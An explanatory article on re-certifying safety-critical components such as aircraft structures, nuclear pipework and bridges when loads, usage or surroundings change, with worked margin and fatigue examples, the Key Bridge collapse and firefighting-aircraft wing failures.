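# Re-certifying safety-critical components when operating conditions change

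## What a certificate covers and how conditions can outgrow it

Re-certification means deciding whether an approved component may stay in service after its loads, surroundings, uses or length of service have changed. Engineers face this decision with aircraft structures, reactor pipework, gas pipelines, pressure vessels and other components whose failure can kill. A regulator approves a component based on the manufacturer's evidence that it is safe for a particular job, but the component then stays in use for decades, and the job can change in that time. Software and AI systems do not wear out, but they raise a similar question when their inputs or uses differ from those their developers tested.

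### What the regulator approves

Aviation has the most explicit certification paperwork. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new model of aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the Code of Federal Regulations, that certificate includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations that the design meets. The design includes drawings, materials, dimensions, manufacturing processes and a section of airworthiness limitations, which lists compulsory inspections and the ages at which parts must be removed. The manufacturer's test reports and computations support the certificate. Each aircraft also needs a separate approval confirming that it matches the design and is fit to fly.

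A certification basis is the set of rules, assumptions, analyses and tests that support an approval. Aviation specialists often use the term for the rules alone, but the wider sense is more useful because an assumption can become outdated even if no rule changes. The operating envelope is the range of loads, surroundings and uses that the approval covers.

A type certificate normally has no expiry date and stays in effect until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. With some exceptions, the design has to meet the rules that were in force when the manufacturer applied. An aircraft can therefore fly for forty years on a valid certificate without an expiry date that would require anyone to check whether operators still use the aircraft as its designers expected.

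### Load, stress and strength

A load is a force on a component, such as cabin air pressing on a fuselage skin or the jolt of a landing on a wheel strut. Stress is that force divided by the area of material that carries it. Strength is the stress at which the material permanently deforms or breaks. A steel rod with a cross-section of 500 square millimetres under a pull of 100,000 newtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes, has a stress of 200 newtons per square millimetre. If the steel breaks at 300, the rod has a safety factor of 1.5.

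The Code of Federal Regulations' *Loads*, a rule for large helicopters, separates limit loads, the largest expected in service, from ultimate loads, which are limit loads multiplied by a safety factor. For airliners, the Code's *Strength and deformation* (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise.

The extra half covers what the designer cannot know exactly, such as a slightly weak batch of metal or a gust a little stronger than the records suggested, so it is not spare capacity for an operator to draw on. It can also shrink with no change in the load. If corrosion reduces the rod's cross-section to 400 square millimetres, the same pull produces a stress of 250, and the factor falls to 1.2.

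### Three margins and how a change uses them up

Nuclear engineers have more precise terms for this. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, takes three kinds of margin (operating, design and analytical) from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The manual explains the first two. *Facilitating Power Uprates at Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute, defines the analytical margin.

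- Operating margin is the distance from the top of normal operation to the operating limit, the most that the component is allowed to bear in use.
- Design margin is the distance from the operating limit to the analysed design limit, the most that the safety analysis supports.
- Analytical margin is the distance from the analysed design limit to the component's ultimate capability, the point at which it gives way.

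The gap between an aircraft's limit load and its ultimate load is a design margin in this sense.

A hypothetical pipe shows how the three interact. At approval, its normal pressure runs up to 80 bar, its operating limit is 90, its analysis supports 110, and it would burst at 150. Some years later, the owner wants more flow, which raises normal pressure to 88 bar. That leaves an operating margin of only 2 bar, too little for ordinary fluctuations, so the owner obtains a higher operating limit of 98. Meanwhile, corrosion has thinned the wall and lowered the bursting pressure to 135 bar. Finally, the engineers replace the old, conservative calculation with a more detailed one, which raises the supported pressure from 110 to 118 bar.

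| Pressure in bar | At approval | After more flow and corrosion | After re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of normal operation | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Operating limit | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Analysed design limit | 110 | 110 | 118 |
| Ultimate capability | 150 | 135 | 135 |
| Operating margin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Design margin | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Analytical margin | 40 | 25 | 17 |

In the last column, the operating and design margins are back to their original values, but the gap between normal operating pressure and burst pressure has fallen from 70 bar to 47. The re-analysis did not restore any of that gap, because the 8 bar it added to the design margin came from the analytical margin.

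Recalculating to recover design margin can be proper. EPRI points out that builders of nuclear plants historically allowed large margins, and it lists equipment upgrades and more advanced analysis as ways to recover margin when an owner raises a reactor's power. If the old calculation was far more pessimistic than necessary, a better one adds real knowledge. But the NRC manual describes the design margin as cover for uncertainties in design, fabrication and reliability, among other things. An engineer who uses some of that margin should be able to name the uncertainty that no longer exists. In the example, the new calculation would have to use the pipe wall's current thickness, because the original drawings don't show the thinning.

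The manual advises owners who plan a large power increase to set up a margin management programme first, partly to check that design documents match the plant and partly to assess the plant's physical condition. In its bulletin *Eliminate Formal Margin Management Programs* (2016), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, later recommended dropping separate programmes as redundant. It said plants already understood their margins and had other tools to track them. The complaint about duplication is fair, but the loss in the pipe example is visible only to someone who looks at all three margins together, and the operators, corrosion inspectors and analysts could easily each be looking after one row of the table.

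### Fatigue, and two ways of living with it

A component that passes every strength calculation can still break from fatigue, the start and growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part alone. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, describes fatigue as a progressive process in which minute cracks form, sometimes in ordinary service and sometimes at a material defect, a corrosion pit or a scratch, and then grow with repeated stress.

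Predicting this requires knowing how often loads occur as well as how large they get. Engineers start with the duty cycle, meaning how often, how long and how hard a component is worked. From it they draw up a load spectrum, which counts how often loads of each size occur over a period of use. The FAA wants the spectrum to be based on measured statistics, or on a conservative estimate where data are lacking. Manufacturers build it from an expected flight plan that covers climb, cruise and descent, flight times, speeds, altitudes and crew training. The spectrum is therefore a forecast of how operators will fly the aircraft for decades, and it is probably the part of the certification basis most vulnerable to a change of use.

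The safe-life method handles fatigue by retiring a part before cracks become dangerous. The manufacturer loads a specimen repeatedly in a test rig, then divides the number of cycles it survived by a scatter factor, for which the FAA's starting value is 3. If a landing-gear leg survives 60,000 simulated landings, the safe life is 20,000 landings, and operators remove each leg in service at that point, however sound it looks. The division is necessary because standard practice treats the life of one specimen as the average life, so without it about half the legs in service would fail before they were due for removal.

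The factor of 3 is a starting point that manufacturers adjust up or down. The FAA allows its use only if they understand how the part fails, control the quality of production and test a representative specimen. They must also account separately for how severe the test loads were compared with expected use. The scatter factor therefore mostly covers differences between one part and the next, and operators cannot rely on it to cover harder flying. If a new use does twice the fatigue damage per landing, the leg reaches the end of its safe life after 10,000 landings, when the logbook still shows 10,000 remaining.

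Damage tolerance assumes instead that cracks will appear. Engineers design the structure so that a cracked part stays strong enough until an inspector finds the crack. They need to know the smallest crack the inspection can reliably detect, the largest crack the structure can bear, and how many flights a crack takes to grow from the first size to the second. The FAA requires the damaged structure to still carry limit load, so the safety factor of 1.5 may be gone by the time a crack reaches the largest permitted size.

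If a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous, inspections every 4,000 flights give at least two chances to catch it in time. If a new use doubles the growth rate, the crack becomes dangerous in 6,000 flights, and the same schedule guarantees only one chance, which an inspector may miss. Damage tolerance leaves more room for error than the safe-life method when conditions change, because inspections provide evidence from the part itself. But its inspection intervals still depend on assumed loads, as a safe life does.

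US rules have shifted towards damage tolerance. An early version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fatigue evaluation of flight structure*, gave manufacturers two options, one of which was to show that the structure could withstand repeated loads. New types of aircraft have had to meet damage tolerance requirements since 1978, according to the FAA's *Damage tolerance data for repairs and alterations*. The FAA guidance keeps an exception for structure where the method is impracticable, such as landing gear.

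Inspection also has a limit, because small cracks can form at many rivet holes at once in an old airframe, each too small to detect reliably, and together they can weaken the structure below its required strength. The FAA calls this widespread fatigue damage and considers it certain in any aircraft that flies long enough without intervention. Manufacturers must therefore set a limit of validity, the number of flights or hours up to which the evidence supports the structural maintenance programme. No aircraft may fly beyond it unless the manufacturer or another applicant gets approval for an extension, typically with further full-scale fatigue tests. For a new type, the full-scale test should last at least twice as long as the limit it supports. While that test is still running, no aircraft in service may exceed half the number of flights simulated so far, which would be 20,000 if the test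 airframe had reached 40,000.

### Five kinds of change

Conditions can outgrow an approval in at least five ways.

| Change | Example | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loads | An owner raises a reactor's power, and more steam flows through the same pipes. | The forces in the original analysis |
| More frequent loads | An airline moves a long-haul aircraft to short routes. | The number of load cycles per year |
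| A harsher environment | Faster-flowing water speeds up corrosion inside a pipe. | The wall thickness or material strength |
| Longer service | An operator wants to fly an aircraft past its limit of validity. | The reach of the test evidence |
| Greater danger around an unchanged component | A developer builds houses beside a gas pipeline. | The harm that a failure would do |

Higher loads are the easiest change to spot because they bring a component closer to a stated limit or past it. Loads can become more frequent without doing either. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year makes 500 landings on six-hour routes but 3,000 on one-hour routes. Each landing is no harder, so the values in a table of pressures or forces like the one above would not change. But a landing-gear leg with a safe life of 20,000 landings would last forty years on the long routes and less than seven on the short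 ones.

The pipeline's steel, pressure and chance of bursting are the same as when the regulator approved it. Only the number of people nearby has changed, and a calculation of the safety margin does not show that. The original margin was enough when a burst would have happened in an empty field. Deciding whether it is enough beside a street requires a judgement about acceptable risk as well as about the strength of the steel.

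Real cases tend to combine these kinds of change. For example, a transport aircraft reassigned to firefighting meets loads that are both heavier and more frequent. Changes also accumulate. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2007) warned that modifications to a nuclear plant and its operation can in some cases take it far from its original design. An owner who compares each change only with the previous one may never notice how far the plant has moved from that design, so the comparison has to be with the certification basis.

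### From noticing to choosing

The response to a change has six steps. Engineers often have to return to an earlier step, since a crack found during an inspection can invalidate a calculation made a month before.

1. Notice the change. The Code of Federal Regulations obliges holders of type certificates to report listed failures to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred, but exempts failures that the holder puts down to improper maintenance or use. Failure reports are therefore a poor way to learn that use has shifted, quite apart from arriving after the damage.
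2. Decide whether the existing approval still covers the component. The NRC has a handy word for the favourable case: an area is "bounded" if the existing analyses already show that operation at a proposed higher power is acceptable.
3. Recalculate the margins and the fatigue life for the new conditions, if the old analysis does not cover them.
4. Inspect the component for damage that its past service has already done, which a calculation can only assume.
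5. Test again where analysis is not convincing alone. The FAA considers fatigue tests on parts taken out of service especially useful when recorders have logged the loads, because engineers then know what the part had been through.
6. Choose what to allow: the new use as proposed, a lower limit, closer monitoring, or a replacement part.

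## Deciding whether a change requires a new approval

Engineers recalculate a component's margins only when something prompts them to check whether the old approval still covers it. In regulated industries, the prompt is usually a legal rule. Regulators of gas pipelines and AI medical devices have written their own rules, but three American ones, two for aircraft and one for nuclear plants, show how much depends on who has to check and when.

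### Three legal tests

The broadest of the three is the U.S. Air Force's test. Paragraph 5.5.7 of *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)*, its standard for keeping aircraft structures sound, requires engineers to recertify a structure "if significant deviations from the certification baseline occur". The baseline is close to what this field calls the certification basis, and the deviations may include changes to usage, damage or expected service life. Recertification provides the data for revising the aircraft's operating limits and maintenance instructions, and it may require another full-scale test. This wording comes from revision C, but anyone applying the test today should use revision D, the Department of Defense's *Aircraft Structural Integrity Program (ASIP)* (2016).

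The Air Force applies this test to its own aircraft even when nobody has proposed a change, for example when crews start flying an unmodified aircraft much harder. The test's weakness is that it gives no figure for "significant". Other paragraphs help a little by requiring engineers to consider updating their crack-growth analysis when average usage, or its extremes, move away from what the analysis assumed. Engineers must update it when damage in service shows that the analysis was less accurate than they expected.

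They also compare the calculated probability of catastrophic structural failure with two limits. The U.S. Air Force considers 1 in 10 million per flight adequate for long-term operation and anything above 1 in 100,000 unacceptable. A hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year, would lose an aircraft about every 330 years at the first limit and about every three years at the second. Between the two limits, engineers have a lot of room for judgement in weighing inspection, repair, restrictions, modification and replacement.

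In civil aviation, the FAA applies the test in section 21.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations when a manufacturer or another company asks to change an approved design. If the change is significant, the altered parts and whatever they affect must meet current rules instead of those that applied to the original design, unless the FAA finds that this would be impractical or would add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if the product does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if "the assumptions used for certification" are no longer valid. Section 21.19 requires a new type certificate only for changes so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again.

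The clause about assumptions is the most useful wording in any of the three tests, because a change of use causes harm by making an assumption false. But the clause takes effect only when someone applies to change the design. An airline that moves a long-haul aircraft to one-hour routes may invalidate the load spectrum without changing the design, so it has no reason to file an application. The limits on flights and hours in the maintenance programme protect that aircraft instead.

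The nuclear test, section 50.59 of Title 10, determines which changes a plant's operator may make alone and which need a licence amendment. Under the NRC's 1999 revision, the operator needs an amendment if a change would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four of these cover "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the plant's safety report already analyses. One covers new types of accident, one covers malfunctions with new results, and one covers changes that exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers around radioactive material. The last covers departures from a calculation method described in the safety report, so it could well apply to a re-analysis like the one that gained the hypothetical pipe 8 bar on paper.

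The operator who wants the change is therefore also the first to judge whether it needs approval. The operator keeps the records and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. This arrangement sensibly saves work at a plant where engineers make small modifications all the time, but it makes the choice of criteria important.

### How small changes add up

Under the nuclear test, operators compare each change with the updated safety report, which already includes earlier changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance for operators treats an increase in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the currently calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Each change can therefore use up 10% of whatever gap remains, which leaves 59% of the original gap after five such changes and 35% after ten. A second ceiling in the guidance stops this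 process earlier for some accidents, but an operator can still use up a considerable part of the margin without ever asking for approval.

The aviation tests guard against this better. The Air Force compares the aircraft with its certification baseline, and the FAA must consider each design change together with all previous relevant ones. Both comparisons still need accurate records. According to MarineLink's *USCG Warns Shipowners to Verify Air Draft, Avoid Bridge Strikes* (2026), a deep-draft ship recently hit a bridge that its crew had calculated it would clear. The ship carried several versions of its plans, and the crew used an outdated one that omitted an antenna above the ship's highest recorded point. Fitting the antenna was a minor change, but leaving it out of the calculation gave the pilot a false clearance margin.

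Better records would not have helped in Baltimore, where the component itself stayed the same.

### The Key Bridge and the growth of ships

The Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in March 1977, when the largest container ships were a little over 210 metres long. Its designers worked from a 1969 specification by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) that did not mention ship strikes, but they still provided some protection. Four dolphins, thick concrete-filled steel cylinders, stood ready to stop or deflect stray ships. Crushable fenders of concrete and timber surrounded Piers 17 and 18, on either side of the shipping channel. In 1980 the 119-metre container ship Blue Nagoya lost its steering and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship, and the pier had minor surface damage. Workers then rebuilt the fender to the original design.

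On 26 March 2024 the Dali, a ship 300 metres long and about ten times as heavy as the Blue Nagoya, missed all four dolphins and hit the same pier. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the ship struck with more than four times the force the pier could withstand. The main spans fell, and six road workers died.

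The expansion of the Panama Canal in 2016 brought far larger ships to Baltimore, and the port's cargo tonnage rose by 72% between 2013 and 2023. The port's harbour safety committee had discussed ship sizes and bridge protection as early as March 2006. At that meeting, a representative of the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, acknowledged that the bridge had not been designed to withstand a collision with a large ship. A state transport official said that AASHTO's 1991 guidelines on ship collisions did not apply because all the bridges in the area were older. The subject appeared in the committee's minutes for years, but the NTSB found that no action followed.

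Those guidelines came out of a disaster in 1980, when a cargo ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and 35 people died. AASHTO responded in 1991 with a method for calculating the risk of collapse. Since 1994 the Federal Highway Administration has required designers of new bridges to minimise that risk, according to an NTSB press release (2025). AASHTO recommended the calculation for existing bridges in 1991 and again in 2009, but it could not compel owners to do it.

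### Calculating the collision risk

AASHTO's Method II estimates the probability that a ship will bring down a bridge in a given year, called the annual frequency of collapse (AF). The formula, from the NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), an interim report on the accident, is:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

| Factor | Meaning | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of ships of a given type, size and loading that could strike the pier each year | Busier traffic |
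| PA | Probability that a ship goes off course | Currents, bends in the channel, other traffic |
| PG | Probability that an off-course ship hits the pier | Wider ships, or a pier closer to the channel |
| PC | Probability that a hit causes a collapse | Heavier or faster ships, or a weaker pier |
| PF | Adjustment for land or structures that block ships: 1 with no protection, close to 0 with nearly complete protection | New dolphins or islands, or ships too large for the old ones |

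Engineers calculate the product for each pier and each class of ship, then add the results. AASHTO sets the limit at 0.0001 a year, or one collapse in 10,000 years, for "critical/essential" bridges, which include important links in the road network that serves national defence. The limit for typical bridges is 0.001 a year.

Suppose that 1,000 ships a year pass a pier with no protection. One in 10,000 goes off course, one in 20 of those hits the pier, and 2% of hits bring it down. The annual frequency of collapse is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0001, where the final 1 reflects the lack of protection. This equals the stricter limit. Thirty years later, 1,500 ships pass each year, and because they are heavier, 8% of hits would bring the pier down. The annual frequency is now 0.0006, six times the limit, even though the pier is as strong as before.

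After the accident, the NTSB did this calculation for the Key Bridge using recent traffic. In 2023, ocean-going ships made 3,775 passages between Piers 17 and 18, which stood only about 60 metres from the edges of the channel. The calculated annual frequency of collapse was 0.001430 for Pier 17 and 0.001442 for Pier 18. Their two neighbours added less than 2% to the total, which was 0.002921, or one collapse in about 342 years. The Key Bridge was classed as critical, and this total is almost 30 times the limit for a critical bridge and nearly three times the limit for a typical one.

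A risk of this size is hard to notice from experience. At 2023 traffic levels, it amounts to one collapse in about 1.3 million passages, so a harbour pilot could have sailed under the bridge for a whole career without seeing any sign of it. But over another fifty years of the same traffic, the chance of a collapse would have been about 14%, compared with 0.5% for a bridge exactly at the limit. The accident does not prove the NTSB's figure, since a single collapse is compatible with many frequencies. However, the method had been public since 1991 and the traffic data predated the accident, so the owner could have calculated much the same figure beforehand.

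### Why nothing prompted the calculation

Certified inspectors examined the bridge in March 2021 and May 2023. They rated the deck, superstructure and supports as satisfactory, and the pier protection as in place and functioning properly. There is no reason to think these ratings were wrong, and the NTSB did not attribute the collapse to any deterioration of the pier. But bridge inspectors document a structure's condition and look for changes since the last visit, so their examinations could not reveal that ships had become larger and more numerous. The fender, though in working order, had only ever been able to protect the pier from a ship like the Blue Nagoya.

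Federal law left a similar gap. The Federal Highway Administration can require owners to assess existing bridges only for their capacity to carry live load, meaning the traffic on the deck. It could have demanded a new calculation if the trucks crossing the Key Bridge had become ten times heavier, but not if the ships passing underneath had. The law treats ships as part of the bridge's surroundings rather than as a load, although a pier has to resist both trucks and ships. US gas pipeline rules, by contrast, require operators to respond when enough people move near a pipeline.

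Neither section 21.101 nor section 50.59 would have worked better here, because the owner was not proposing a change. The Air Force's wording might have, since its list of deviations is open-ended, but only if someone had been comparing the ships with those of 1977.

The NTSB's final report, adopted in November 2025, separated the cause of the collision from the causes of the collapse. The Dali lost power because a badly placed label had kept a signal wire from seating properly in its terminal. The bridge's vulnerability contributed to the collapse and the deaths, and the NTSB concluded that the Maryland Transportation Authority could have reduced that vulnerability if it had done the recommended calculation. Better wiring on ships would not remove the danger, because most of the bridge strikes in the Coast Guard's records for 2002 to 2023 were unrelated to lost power, propulsion or steering.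 In those years, large ocean-going ships struck 40 of the 176 US bridges that state and federal officials had identified on their routes.

The Authority broke no rule by not calculating the bridge's annual frequency of collapse, but the figure would have strengthened the case for spending money on protection. An owner needs it to compare the expected loss with the cost of protection. Replacing the Key Bridge is estimated to cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. At an annual frequency of 0.002921, the expected loss was therefore about $13 million to $15 million a year, before counting any deaths. After studies in 2019, the owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge chose to add eight dolphins, each 24 metres across, for $90 million to $100 million. Protection at that price would have paid for itself at the Key Bridge in about six to eight years if it had removed the whole risk. This is only a rough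 indication, because the NTSB cautions that designs and costs do not transfer directly from one bridge to another.

### What the other owners found

The NTSB then searched for other bridges built before 1996 that were high enough for ocean-going ships, had piers in the water and had at least 100 passages by such ships a year. It found 72. The owners of four had recently assessed them, and in March 2025 the NTSB urged the 30 owners of the other 68 to calculate their bridges' annual frequencies of collapse.

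The NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4* shows that, of the 36 bridges with a result by 25 November 2025, 14 were over their limit and 22 were under. Owners were still working on results for another 32. The 14 include both spans of the Chesapeake Bay Bridge, which belongs to the same Authority as the Key Bridge. The owners of all 14 were planning ways to reduce the risk.

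The NTSB has not verified the owners' calculations behind these results, and it has corrected one mix-up between two bridges in Philadelphia. It also lists New Jersey's Newark Bay Bridge as over the limit, although its final report a week earlier had put that bridge's owner among those with results below the limit. The limit is stricter for critical bridges than for typical ones, so a typical bridge with an annual frequency of 0.0009 passes while a critical one at 0.0002 does not.

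A bridge's age has turned out to be a poor guide to its risk of collapse. The Golden Gate Bridge opened forty years before the Key Bridge, but Hoodline (2026) reports that a study completed in February 2026 put its chance of collapse from a ship strike at between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 70,000 a year. That is well under the limit, even without counting tug escorts and traffic control. *Major report on Golden Gate Bridge safety makes one thing very clear* (2026) attributes this partly to the strength of the south tower.

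Jimenez, Chakroborty and colleagues (2026), at Johns Hopkins University, looked beyond the NTSB's list. They followed the Method II approach for 357 US bridges and found a high risk of a ship strike at 54. Their number is not directly comparable with the owners' 14, because a strike does not necessarily cause a collapse. The Coast Guard also investigated the risks that larger ships bring to ports and found that ports across the country remain vulnerable to a disaster like the one in Baltimore, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges* (2026).

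In July 2026, the Mackinac Bridge Authority's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* gave the Michigan bridge's annual frequency of collapse as 0.000097, just under the limit of 0.0001. It quoted the review's description of this as "comfortably" within the limit, which seems generous. The frequency rises in proportion to the number of ships, so about 3% more traffic of the same kind would put the bridge over the limit. The NTSB recommended that owners calculate the frequency and report the result, but it set no date for doing so again.

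## Measuring how a component is really used

The NTSB learned from traffic records how many ships had passed the Key Bridge. An aircraft's logbook is much less informative about the loads on its wings, because an hour of level cruising and an hour of diving towards forest fires both count as one hour. Engineers have to measure the loads in flight to find out whether a load spectrum still matches an aircraft's real use.

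### Recording the loads

The basic instrument is an accelerometer near the aircraft's centre of gravity. Engineers convert its readings to a vertical load factor, measured in g. The wings carry the aircraft's weight in level flight, at 1 g, and twice that in a 2 g pull-up.

The same load factor puts more force on a full aircraft than on an empty one, so engineers also need to know the weight. *Flight Loads and Airframe Usage Analysis of Next-Generation Airtankers* (Rokhsaz, Kliment and Rollins, 2026) analyses recordings from converted airliners that drop fire retardant. On firefighting flights, these aircraft took off at an average of 39.7 tonnes and landed at 26.7, losing about a third of their weight.

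An accelerometer gives one figure for the whole aircraft and cannot show how the force spreads through the structure. A strain gauge, a small sensor glued to the metal, measures how much the metal stretches, which gives the stress at that spot only. *Consolidation and Analysis of Loading Data in Firefighting Operations*, an FAA report from 2005, suggests monitoring all major parts of a firefighting aircraft with strain gauges throughout its life. It warns that the cost may be prohibitive and that large numbers of gauges may not stay reliable for long.

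Flight recorder data let an analyst tell whether a high load came from a drop, a turn or a landing. The U.S. Forest Service's *Airworthiness Assurance Guide for Aerial Firefighting and Natural Resource Aircraft* (2015) lists 29 channels for a basic system, including airspeed, flap position, tank doors and the amount of retardant on board. The Forest Service wants operators to use the data to manage each aircraft individually. A fleet average would overstate usage for an aircraft that makes 100 drops a year and, more dangerously, understate it for one that makes 300.

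Recorders also produce faulty data. Slightly over 27% of the flights that Rokhsaz and colleagues examined had no reliable airspeed data, and one recording settled at 450 knots on an aircraft with a limit of about 300 knots. Faulty weight records for one of the two aircraft types made some calculations impossible.

### From a recording to a load spectrum

The newer recorders take 32 readings a second, but counting loads requires only the peaks and valleys. Some apparent peaks are local vibrations of the structure, and counting them would make the air seem much rougher than it was. Rokhsaz and colleagues therefore filtered out vibrations faster than about eight cycles per second before counting.

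They then used the peaks-between-means method, which counts only the largest departure each time the load leaves its average and returns. They ignored anything within 0.05 g of the average. Suppose the load factor goes from 1.0 to 1.3, dips to 1.2, climbs to 1.6, falls to 0.7 and returns to 1.0. The method counts one peak at 1.6 and one valley at 0.7, and skips the small peak at 1.3. Rainflow counting, another common method in fatigue work, would also count the dip from 1.3 to 1.2 as a small cycle. Either method can be suitable, but an analyst comparing two spectra has to use the same method for both.

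Rokhsaz and colleagues also separated the loads by cause. They attributed a peak to a manoeuvre if it lasted two seconds or longer, and to a gust if it was shorter. The distinction is useful because an operator can ask pilots to fly more gently but can do little about turbulence over a fire.

The last step is to calculate how many times per 1,000 flight hours the load reached or exceeded each level. This gives a load spectrum that engineers can compare with the one in the certification basis.

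### Comparing two spectra

The simplest way to compare two kinds of use is to count how often each load level occurs in each. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) includes a comparison of this kind, published by NASA in 1974, between firefighting aircraft and commercial transports. The firefighting aircraft met manoeuvre loads between 2.0 and 2.4 g almost 1,000 times as often as the transports did. They also exceeded both their limit and their ultimate manoeuvre load factors, while the transports never reached their limit in almost six times as many flight hours. NASA concluded that firefighting should be expected to shorten an aircraft's structural life.

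A level-by-level comparison gives a different ratio at each level, but a maintenance planner needs a single number. The damage rate factor is the number of hours of the original use that cause the same fatigue damage as one hour of the new use. To calculate it, engineers weight each load by the damage it does, which rises steeply as the load increases. The figures below are hypothetical, and the damage is in arbitrary units.

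| Load above 1 g | Damage per load | Transport: loads per 1,000 hours | Firefighting: loads per 1,000 hours | Transport: damage | Firefighting: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.0 g | 10 | 20 | 250 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 1.5 g | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Total | | 1,020 | 2,280 | 1,200 | 6,000 |

The number of loads a little more than doubles, but the damage increases fivefold, so the damage rate factor is 5. The 30 largest firefighting loads make up about 1% of the count and cause a quarter of the damage. A recorder that missed them would make the new use look much milder than it is.

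In 1996 Conair, a Canadian company that builds and operates firefighting aircraft, reported that an hour of firefighting was 5.7 times as severe as an hour of typical transport flying for the Fokker F27, an airliner it had converted. Conair divided the F27's inspection intervals and life limits by this factor, so an inspection due every 5,700 hours in airline service would be due every 1,000 hours in firefighting.

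### Three wing failures

American operators of firefighting aircraft had no such factor for their planes, many of which were old military aircraft. Between 1994 and 2002, three of these aircraft lost their wings over fires, and all eight people on board died. Two were Lockheed C-130A Hercules transports and the third was a P4Y Privateer, a Navy aircraft from 1944. The NTSB found fatigue cracks in all three.

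| Accident | Cracks | What hid them | Military hours | Later hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-130A, Pearblossom, California, August 1994 | 15 mm in the lower skin of the right wing, 20 mm in the metal sheet over it | The sheet covered the skin crack | 19,547 | 742 |
| C-130A, Walker, California, June 2002 | 30 cm in the lower skin where the right wing meets the fuselage | A similar sheet | 19,547 | 2,316 |
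| P4Y, Estes Park, Colorado, July 2002 | 53 cm in the front spar, the main beam of the left wing | The retardant tanks | Unknown | 8,200 since 1969 |

The cracks in the 1994 aircraft seem short, since Lockheed put the critical length in the skin at 44 mm. But searchers recovered only a small part of that wing, and the NTSB thought the cracks might have been longer. The recorded hours are also doubtful, because both aircraft are listed as leaving military service with exactly 19,547 hours, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A government transfer order supports the figure for the Walker aircraft, so any error is probably in the other aircraft's figure.

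The Walker accident is the best documented. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Accident Final Report*, the aircraft was making its sixth drop of the day when the wings folded upwards. The load factor was about 2.4 g, above the 2.0 g limit with the flaps extended, but an undamaged wing should have survived it. Lockheed calculated that the wing broke at about 30% of its design strength because cracks had weakened several parts of it.

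The operator, Hawkins and Powers, based its inspections on Air Force instructions for a military transport. The aircraft's civilian approval specified the versions in force in 1988 and left out the Air Force's heaviest maintenance. In military service, mechanics eventually removed every skin panel from the wing's centre section every 42 months, examined it and replaced it if it was cracked. Hawkins and Powers made twelve kinds of detailed check on the centre section, but none specifically covered the rivet holes under the sheet where the fatal crack began. The company based its programme for the P4Y on military manuals from the 1950s.

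Lockheed estimated that a C-130 used for firefighting could need inspections up to 12 times as often as one used for typical military transport. The operator's longest interval for detailed wing inspections was 2,400 flight hours, so inspecting 12 times as often would mean an interval of 200 hours. The last such inspection was in June 1996, 1,446 flight hours before the accident. At 200-hour intervals, seven more would have been due before the accident, but they would have helped only if inspectors had also looked under the sheet.

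NASA's comparison was one of several warnings before the accidents. In an industry study from 1983 to 1989, firefighting aircraft carried recorders, and one aircraft, a C-119, exceeded 2.5 g on 17% of its drops. In May 1993 the Department of the Interior banned C-130A tankers from fires on its land because it doubted their maintenance, but lifted the ban 18 days later, after the FAA presented a plan of action. The Air Force urged the FAA to require the full military maintenance programme. At a meeting that August, operators objected to the cost and the Forest Service said that existing programmes appeared adequate. The first C-130A broke up a year later, and by the time of the second accident the FAA had not imposed any additional inspections.

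However, another NASA study from the early 1970s found no adverse effects on the structure of the P2V, a converted Navy patrol aircraft. This finding was a reason to measure each aircraft type separately, but it did not justify keeping a transport aircraft's inspection schedule.

Responsibility for the aircraft was also unclear. Firefighting for the government counted as a public operation, so most FAA maintenance rules did not apply to those flights, even though the same aircraft could spend the rest of the year on civilian work under FAA oversight. The NTSB found that Hawkins and Powers lacked the engineering expertise to work out the stresses of firefighting and that the government agencies' oversight was inadequate. In 1985 Lockheed had told operators of later C-130 models to remove some of the reinforcing sheets because the sheets could concentrate stress, but its bulletin did not cover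 the C-130A, which the company no longer supported.

### What 2,316 hours might have amounted to

Conair's factor gives a rough idea of how much the logged hours understated the damage to the Walker aircraft. If all 2,316 of its civilian hours were firefighting, and each did 5.7 times the damage of an hour of transport flying, they were equivalent to about 13,200 hours of transport flying. Adding the 19,547 military hours gives about 32,700 equivalent hours, compared with 21,863 in the logbook.

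The factor is for the F27, which has a different wing, so this calculation is only an illustration and not an estimate of the C-130A's true fatigue damage. Lockheed's figure of 12 is an upper estimate of how much more often inspections should occur, so it cannot replace the F27 factor.

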